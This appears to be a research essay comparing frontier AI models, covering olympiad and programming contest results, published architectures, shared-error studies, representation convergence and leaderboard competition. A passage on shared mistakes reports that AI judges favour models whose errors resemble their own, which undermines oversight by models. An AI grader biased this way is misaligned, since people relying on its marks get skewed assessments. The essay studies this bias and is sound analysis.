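There is little evidence about when each company's model became capable of a gold-medal score. In March 2025 no available model did well at first on the USAMO, an American contest of similar format and difficulty, according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025). In May, Google announced that Deep Think had solved a medium-hard USAMO problem, which was harder than any of the five IMO problems it solved in July. Google therefore had most of the capability needed for a gold-medal score two months before the IMO. OpenAI tried its model on the IMO after seeing how it did on related tasks, but has not said when it first saw those results. One company could have been several months ahead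 of the other.

The matching scores are also weak evidence of equal ability. Chen, who rates the difficulty of olympiad problems, put the first five between 5 and 25 and the sixth at 50. Any system that could reliably solve medium problems but not extremely hard ones would have scored 35. The same gap affected human contestants, 45 of whom scored 35.

Two more companies, the American start-up Harmonic and ByteDance, solved five problems using systems that write formal proofs. The choice of problems most likely explains why such different methods all solved exactly five.

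The case still rules out the most direct kinds of copying. Google could not have distilled OpenAI's unreleased model, and its work on Deep Think was already public in May. Other causes of the similar results remain possible, because both companies had large budgets, could read the same papers on reinforcement learning, and had known since Google's 2024 result that AI was one point short of a gold medal. Neither team relied on the other's July result, but they were not independent of each other's earlier work.

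### Public models on the same problems

In *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck et al., 2025), researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT tested six publicly available models on the 2025 problems. Each model wrote 32 proofs for every problem and judged them in a knockout tournament, and two human experts independently marked the winner. The team repeated this four times and averaged the marks.

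None of the six reached the 19 points needed for a bronze medal. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored highest with 16.0, but it was released after the contest, so the model may have been trained on the problems. The others were Gemini 2.5 Pro (13.3), OpenAI's o3 (7.0) and o4-mini (6.0), xAI's Grok 4 (5.0), and a May 2025 update of DeepSeek's R1 (2.9). The table compares the two best with the unreleased models. Because of rounding, GPT-5's column adds up to slightly more than its total.

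| Problem | Subject | Chen's difficulty rating | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | OpenAI's and Google's unreleased models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics and geometry | 5 | 2.3 | 1.0 | 7 |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7 |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | 1.8 | 5.0 | 7 |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7 |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | 6.8 | 4.0 | 7 |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 |
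| Total | | | 16.0 | 13.3 | 35 |

Part of the apparent gap between the public and unreleased models came from how much computing each one used. After looking at some of the 32 raw proofs, one judge estimated that the scores would have fallen below 10%, or about four points, without the selection step. By that estimate, writing more proofs and picking among them more than tripled the best scores. Each GPT-5 run cost $54 and each Gemini run cost $108.

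In *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, Huang and Yang (2025) went further without training anything. They noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost always used up its limit of 32,768 reasoning tokens before finishing a problem, so their program lets the model continue over many turns. The model writes a solution and improves it, and then a second prompt tells it to act as a strict examiner and list every error and gap. The model revises the proof and examines it again. The program accepts a proof only if it passes this check five times in a row.

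With this program, Huang and Yang reported correct solutions to the same five problems from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and later from Grok 4 and GPT-5. If they are right, three rival companies were already selling, or would soon sell, models that could reach a gold-medal score with enough time and careful prompting. That would make the July results much less surprising.

Epoch AI warned that nobody had independently verified the result and that Huang and Yang had not registered their method before the contest. Because they knew which problems they needed to solve, they could keep adjusting the program until it worked. A later test by MathArena partly answers this worry. MathArena ran the Gemini version of the program on a 2025 contest for university students, held after Huang and Yang had published their code. The program scored 94.5%, which would have placed third among 434 human participants, while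 Gemini 2.5 Pro alone scored 57.7% and would have placed 92nd.

### DeepSeek's open model, four months later

In November 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, an open-weight model that solved problems one to five and so also scored 35 points. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains how DeepSeek rewarded proofs, an explanation that neither OpenAI nor Google had given for its own model.

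Mathematicians marked a sample of proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the team trained a verifier model to predict these marks. The verifier could give a bad proof the correct low mark but justify it with errors that did not exist, so the team trained another model to check whether the errors it listed were real. This raised the average quality of the verifier's reports on held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96.

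The team then trained a model to write proofs, again using GRPO. The model also had to mark its own work. If the output follows the required format, its reward is:

reward = 0.76 × proof mark + 0.24 × self-assessment mark

The self-assessment mark is high when the model's verdict on its proof agrees with the verifier's and the errors it names are real. A model scores 0.24 for a worthless proof that it rates as worthless, 0 if it rates the same proof as perfect, and the maximum of 1 for a correct proof that it rates as complete. The best strategy is therefore to find and fix mistakes before submitting the proof.

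DeepSeek also used a lot of computation at answer time. For each problem, the model wrote 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times, for 4,096 checks in all. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight critical reports from the checks, and wrote 512 revised proofs. It repeated this process until a proof passed all 64 checks, for up to 16 rounds.

The result is weaker evidence than Google's because experts working for DeepSeek marked the proofs, and the problems and solutions had been public for four months. DeepSeek had collected its training problems from an online olympiad forum, so the model may have been trained on some of the 2025 problems or discussions of them.

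Shao and colleagues call Google's result an "existence proof" that language models can verify complex proofs. The remark fits the demonstration effect, but it comes in a review of earlier work and does not show when DeepSeek began its project. The company already had an experienced mathematics team, which had published a system for formal proofs in April 2025. Google's announcement may have encouraged a team that was already close to succeeding. DeepSeek still had to develop a way of rewarding proofs that the July announcements did not describe.

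### Problem six

Problem six asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles needed to cover a 2025 × 2025 grid while leaving exactly one square bare in every row and column. One simple arrangement leaves the diagonal bare and puts a strip on either side of it in each row, except the first and last rows, which need only one strip. This takes 2 × 2025 − 2 = 4,048 tiles. Other arrangements use far fewer, but Epoch AI infers from the marks that no language model found the minimum, let alone proved it. OpenAI's researchers said that their model recognized that it could not solve the problem.

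Most human contestants also failed problem six. Of the 630, 569 scored zero on it and only six solved it completely, according to TBPN Digest's *Human teenagers outscored Google DeepMind and OpenAI at the International Math Olympiad* (2025). By Chen's account, about 90 contestants essentially solved five problems or more, so even in this group only about one in 15 solved problem six. If each company's model had independently had a one-in-15 chance of solving it, both would have failed 87% of the time, so we should expect a shared miss even from two unrelated systems.

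Difficulty for humans doesn't fully predict difficulty for models. Problem one was the easiest for people, yet none of the public models MathArena tested solved it. A person can see that one of the lines in the problem must run along a side of a triangle, and that removing it leaves a smaller version of the same problem. OpenAI's and Google's models both proved this step with paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributes to a lack of spatial intuition in language models. Problem six also depends on picturing an arrangement, so it may have been even harder for the models than its rating suggests. A single problem can't show whether its general difficulty or its need for spatial intuition was the obstacle. Finding out whether models from different companies generally make the same mistakes would take far more questions.

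### The programming finals and the 2026 olympiad

Google and OpenAI also both entered the September 2025 finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where university teams write programs to solve 12 problems. *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Lin and Cheng, 2025) presents Google's gold-level result as building directly on its olympiad work. Google's entry solved 10 problems, and OpenAI announced on the same day, 17 September, that its own had solved all 12. The companies' scores differed here but not at the olympiad, probably because the programming contest had more problems and a better spread of difficulty.

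*Gemini achieved gold-medal performance at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* (Breuer, 2025) reports that Gemini also solved Problem C, which no university team solved. Models can therefore sometimes solve problems that nearly every human contestant fails, so their failure on problem six was not inevitable.

Huawei and the Chinese social-media company Xiaohongshu each said that its model had scored 100% at the next olympiad, in July 2026, and they were the first AI developers to announce results, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100pc at top maths contest* (2026), an AFP story of 23 July. AFP expected that others might follow. Seven of the 666 human contestants also got full marks, according to the version of the story in the Hong Kong paper The Standard, *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

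These are the companies' own claims, although Xiaohongshu's statement refers to the IMO's official judging. Neither company had led Epoch's index, and in 2025 neither was among the developers known to have a gold-level score. If the claims are correct, two developers from outside the leading group beat the best AI results of 2025 within a year. They had access to DeepSeek's published method and downloadable model, which OpenAI and Google did not have in July 2025, but nobody has shown whether they used them.

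## Whether the models themselves are alike

Comparing published designs and the answers to thousands of questions gives better evidence of whether rival developers build similar systems than the one olympiad problem that OpenAI's and Google's models both failed. Any similarity is also a clue to why the developers reached similar capabilities at about the same time, although some of it may arise because the task has few good solutions.

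### Four published designs

Outsiders can compare designs in detail only when a developer has released the weights. The table describes four large models, based on the configuration files and technical reports their developers published.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | Kimi K2 | Qwen3-235B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | DeepSeek | Moonshot AI | Alibaba | OpenAI |
| Release | December 2024 | July 2025 | April 2025 | August 2025 |
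| Total parameters | 671 billion | About 1 trillion | 235 billion | 117 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 37 billion | 32 billion | 22 billion | 5 billion |
| Layers | 61 | 61 | 94 | 36 |
| Numbers representing each token | 7,168 | 7,168 | 4,096 | 2,880 |
| Attention heads | 128 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Experts per layer | 256 | 384 | 128 | 128 |
| Experts used per token | 8 | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| Keys and values | Compressed | Compressed | Shared between heads | Shared between heads |

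All four are transformers with a mixture of experts, and they share many smaller parts. They mark each token's position by rotating the numbers that represent it, keep those numbers in a workable range with the same kind of normalization, and use the same type of gated calculation inside each expert. Researchers at the University of Edinburgh, Google and the Chinese company Zhuiyi published these three methods between 2019 and 2021, and Meta used all of them in LLaMA. Developers working alone might each have arrived at a mixture of experts, because it saves computation. But they probably would not have made the same three minor choices when other options work about as well, so published methods are the best explanation for the shared design.

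Kimi K2 is much closer to DeepSeek-V3 than the other two are. It has the same number of layers, the same width and the same compressed keys and values, and its configuration file lists DeepSeek's code as its architecture. Moonshot used half as many attention heads and 50% more experts, and trained the model with a different optimizer (the rule for adjusting the parameters after each batch). Like Mistral with Large 3, Moonshot started from a design that DeepSeek had released openly.

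Qwen3 and gpt-oss differ from DeepSeek-V3 and from each other in depth and width, so neither looks like a copy of a rival's network. gpt-oss also offers a rare look at OpenAI's work, and its architecture is ordinary. Either OpenAI's lead in 2025 did not come from an unusual architecture, or the company left its better ideas out of a model it was giving away.

### Measuring shared mistakes

A network's design does not determine what it learns, so researchers also compare models' answers. Mistakes are more useful for this than correct answers, because two good models will agree on most questions just by being right.

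Suppose that model A gets 80 of 100 four-option questions right and model B gets 70. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 56 questions (0.8 × 0.7) and both wrong on 6 (0.2 × 0.3), so they would succeed or fail together on 62. Now suppose that the actual results are these:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 65 | 15 |
| A wrong | 5 | 15 |

They succeed or fail together on 80 questions, 18 more than expected. A measure called error consistency divides this excess by the largest excess possible:

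(observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47

A value of 0 means that the models' mistakes are unrelated, and 1 means that the models always fail together. But the measure counts two wrong answers as a match even if the models chose different ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) corrects this with a measure called CAPA. If A and B chose the same wrong option on nine of the 15 questions that both failed, they gave the same answer on 65 + 9 = 74 questions. Unrelated models would do so on 58, which is the 56 that both would get right plus a third of the 6 that both would get wrong. CAPA is then (0.74 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.38. CAPA also uses each model's probabilities for the options where they are available, so a model that is 51% sure of an answer counts differently from one that is 99% sure.

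A simpler method is to count how often the models chose the same wrong option on the questions both failed. In the example, they did so on nine of 15, or 60%, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the three wrong options.

### What the error studies found

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, applied the simpler method to two public collections of answers. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. On a Hugging Face leaderboard, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42%, against about 13% for random choice. Every pair of models on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm gave the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict.

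Random choice is a weak baseline, however, because test writers choose wrong options that will tempt someone with partial knowledge, such as the result of forgetting the last step of a calculation. Two students who have never met will often pick the same wrong option, and two unrelated models might too. The questions could therefore explain the averages without shared data or copying.

The differences between pairs of models are better evidence. In Kim and colleagues' regression on HELM data, two models of average accuracy gave the same wrong answer to 60% of the questions they both missed. For two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure was about 74%. Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. On Hugging Face, sharing a company added seven points, sharing a base architecture added eight, and above-average accuracy in both models added five.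 A company that reuses its own data and code would produce the company effect. But the accuracy effect remained after the regression controlled for company, so something also makes accurate models from different companies fail alike.

A few pairs of models were suspiciously close. Google's text-unicorn and Palmyra X V3, from the American company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both failed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. Shared training text does not normally produce agreement this high. It would be more likely that one model was built on the other, or that the leaderboard's records contain a mistake.

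Kim and colleagues also had 20 models from five companies rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. In a simulated market, 20 firms each picked a model at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if the firms had ranked applicants at random. Some of this reflects real differences in fit, since an unqualified applicant should be rejected everywhere, but a firm that switches supplier does not get an independent assessment.

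Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models from the same Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models in its group from other developers. CAPA rose clearly with accuracy, both on MMLU-Pro and on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The two studies used some of the same data, so this is not independent confirmation. But comparing only across developers does rule out the explanation that the trend comes from companies deriving new models from their own old ones.

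It does not rule out one company training on answers from another's model, or several companies training on ChatGPT answers collected from the web. A preliminary analysis by Goel and colleagues gives two hints about the cause. The trend was stronger in models post-trained to follow instructions, the stage where distillation has most of its effect. That is consistent with copying, but also with developers buying similar example answers or aiming at the same tests. Models built on Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, did not seem much less alike, so a shared architecture is probably not the main reason.

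Mistakes in the answer key could create a similar trend. Suppose three of 100 questions have the wrong key and good models give the true answer to each. Those three make up a tenth of the apparent errors of a model marked wrong on 30 questions, but nearly a third for a model marked wrong on ten. Two accurate models would then seem to share more mistakes, even though both answered those three questions correctly. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which is some evidence against this explanation, because a question with a wrong key looks very hard.

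Another experiment by Goel and colleagues suggests how one model can come to resemble another without copying its solutions. Nine models judged the free-text answers of 39 others, without seeing the correct answers, and gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. The preference remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A developer that uses a rival's model to grade answers during reinforcement learning, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude, would therefore partly reward its own model for resembling the grader.

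Nearly all the models learned from the same public web, so none of these comparisons can show whether they make the same mistakes because they share training data or because the questions are hard. A better test would compare models pretrained only on text from before ChatGPT with later models of equal accuracy. If the older models had just as many mistakes in common, ChatGPT's answers on the web could not be the main cause.

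### Questions without a right answer

Similarity between models might matter more for questions with many acceptable answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to a chatbot. They gave 100 of these to 25 models, and each model answered every request 50 times. They compared answers by converting each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculating how closely two embeddings pointed in the same direction. The result is near 1 for texts with the same meaning and near 0 for unrelated texts.

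The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked for a product description of an iPhone case. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same sentence word for word when asked for a motto on success and wealth. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to a request came from about eight different models on average.

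DeepSeek-V3's answers scored 0.81 for similarity with those of GPT-4o, made by the company DeepSeek had allegedly copied, and 0.82 with those of a model from Alibaba, a Chinese rival. This weakens the idea that direct copying from OpenAI explains the likeness, unless Alibaba had copied too. Jiang and colleagues leave the cause open and mention shared data pipelines and AI-written text in the training data as possibilities.

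*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) objected to the baseline used by Jiang and colleagues. They had compared their figures with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2, though they call this only a reference for the scale. Any two sensible answers to the same request will score higher, because they share a topic and often a format. Schaeffer and colleagues went back to the original answers of 43 of the models and picked out pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, about the same as the least similar models in the original comparison, at 0.71.

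Some of the effect remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. In the original study, 61% of pairs of answers from the same model scored above 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not establish the "hivemind", but they do not claim that it is false.

Their labels for metaphors about time show how hard it is to find the cause. In the original data, 90% of answers compared time to a river. A model trained on human writing should do this often, because people have used the comparison since ancient Greece. To find out whether models overdo it, researchers need to know what people write when given the same request. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers from paid volunteers but suspected that most of them had used a language model. Kim and colleagues cite a study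 by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found that the models' answers were much more alike than the people's. If that holds for ordinary requests, the likeness comes from more than the wording of the request.

The models also give more varied answers when prompted to. With a prompt that told the model it was a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that Schaeffer and colleagues could classify. This suggests that the models know other metaphors and that part of their similarity comes from default habits, which developers mostly set in post-training. Those habits could come from similar human raters or from training on one another's answers, and the embeddings cannot distinguish the two. The stylistic tests for distillation had the same weakness.

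### Whether the networks see the world alike

A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that as networks grow, their representations are "converging to a shared statistical model of reality", even when their training data and objectives differ. This would explain similarities between models without copying or common methods. The name refers to Plato's view that a single ideal reality lies behind what we perceive.

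Two networks may represent an input with lists of numbers of different lengths, so Huh and colleagues compare which inputs each network places close together. Suppose we have 1,000 captioned pictures. For each picture, we find the ten pictures that an image model places nearest to it and the ten captions that a language model places nearest to its caption. We then count how many of those captions belong to those pictures. If the models were unrelated, about 1% of the captions would match on average (10/999).

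By this measure, among 78 vision models, those that could handle more tasks were more alike. Better language models also matched better vision models more closely. Huh and colleagues explain the trend by arguing that a network that has to do many tasks well has fewer workable ways to represent the world than one that does a single task, and that a larger network is more likely to find one of them.

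The match between vision and language models is the most useful evidence here on whether the problem itself makes models alike, because a model trained only on images cannot have copied a language model's answers. The match could still come from shared data in a loose sense, since people choose both what to photograph and what to write about.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some common similarity scores rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. Wider networks represent each input with more numbers, which leaves more room for accidental correlation when the number of test inputs is fixed. Depth also raises the scores because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two 12-layer networks allow 144 comparisons and two 80-layer networks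 allow 6,400, so the best match between the deeper pair will be higher by chance alone.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairs, so that captions no longer belonged to their pictures, and recalculated the similarity each time. They counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced. For measures of the overall arrangement, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared. The networks still matched in which inputs they placed near each other, but not in how far apart they placed them. Large networks may therefore place a picture of a cat near one of a lynx but differ in the distance they put between cats and cars.

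Others accept some likeness but dispute what it means. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that better performance is linked to greater similarity only under the nearest-neighbour measure, and that there is no consensus on what the networks are converging to. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings align but rejects the Platonic reading, arguing that the underlying reality is not itself a representation, so representations cannot converge to it. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), such correlations cannot distinguish models that track the same reality from models that have picked up the same accidental patterns.

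Even the strongest version of the hypothesis would explain little about timing, because it predicts that two large networks will end up alike whether the follower finishes three months or three years after the leader. At most, it helps explain short lags, since a follower that scales up would get similar abilities without knowing how the leader trained its model.

### Competing on the same leaderboard

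Developers may also become alike because they all want to win the same contests. Raman, Fang and Chen (2026), in *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, model this as a game. Each developer divides its investment among skills such as mathematics and coding, and each has its own efficiency at turning investment into ability. Its payoff is:

payoff = average over rivals of Σ (weight of skill × chance of beating the rival at it) − cost of investment

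The sum covers all skills, each weighted by how much it counts on the leaderboard. Raman and colleagues look for equilibria, in which no developer can gain by changing only its own investment. If all developers are equally efficient at everything, there is an equilibrium in which they build models with identical abilities.

Developers that are efficient at different skills can end up with different models. In one example, two skills count equally toward the leaderboard score, and each developer is four times as efficient as its rival at one of them, so each invests only in the skill it is better at. But a leaderboard that gives one skill much more weight can cancel out this effect. In another example, one skill counts for 65% of the score, and two developers with very different efficiencies end up with almost the same mix of abilities because both concentrate on that skill. Common tests can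 therefore make models alike even if their developers share no data or methods.

Raman and colleagues analyzed Arena ratings of 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026, in eight categories of request. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold between July 2024 and September 2026. A model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the votes. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model shrank by 53%. Arena does not separate strong models well, which may account for some of this convergence.

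Developers also improved most where they were weakest. Across 12 developers, each additional 10 points by which a model trailed the best rival in a category was associated with 4.8 more points of improvement in the developer's next flagship. The pattern remained after correction for rating errors, which can make a model look unusually weak before a release and so exaggerate its later improvement. Developers working on the same tests could produce this pattern, but so could followers adopting published methods or copying the leader in the area where it is strongest. Raman and colleagues make no claim about the cause.

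The analysis found little sign of a common profile of strengths, but its method would have missed one. It removed each developer's overall strength and each category's average, then compared what was left. If every developer had exactly the same profile, only random error would remain, and the results would look much the same.

The persistence of particular strengths is more convincing. Of 104 combinations of developer and category, 29 were either above expectation in every quarter or below it in every quarter. For example, Anthropic's models were always weaker than expected on English requests, and Cohere's were always stronger than expected in creative writing. If the direction had been random and independent each quarter, fewer than one combination would be expected to stay the same throughout. This comparison overstates the evidence, because the same model can remain a developer's best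 for several quarters. The strengths also shrank later in the period, so developers may be slowly becoming more alike.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had similar profiles, as did Google's and Meta's. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, so the first similarity could reflect know-how they brought with them, but no comparable history links Google and Meta.

*The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (Amin, 2026) gives weak support for lasting differences between developers. It compares scores on science questions and software repair for 34 models from ten developers, mostly as reported by the companies. For a given software score, Google's models scored 5.5 points above the general trend on the science questions, and Anthropic's scored 6.9 points below it. Both figures are smaller than the roughly eight points by which a single model typically differs from the trend. Anthropic's models also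 moved back and forth between releases, so a company's emphasis can evidently change from one model to the next.
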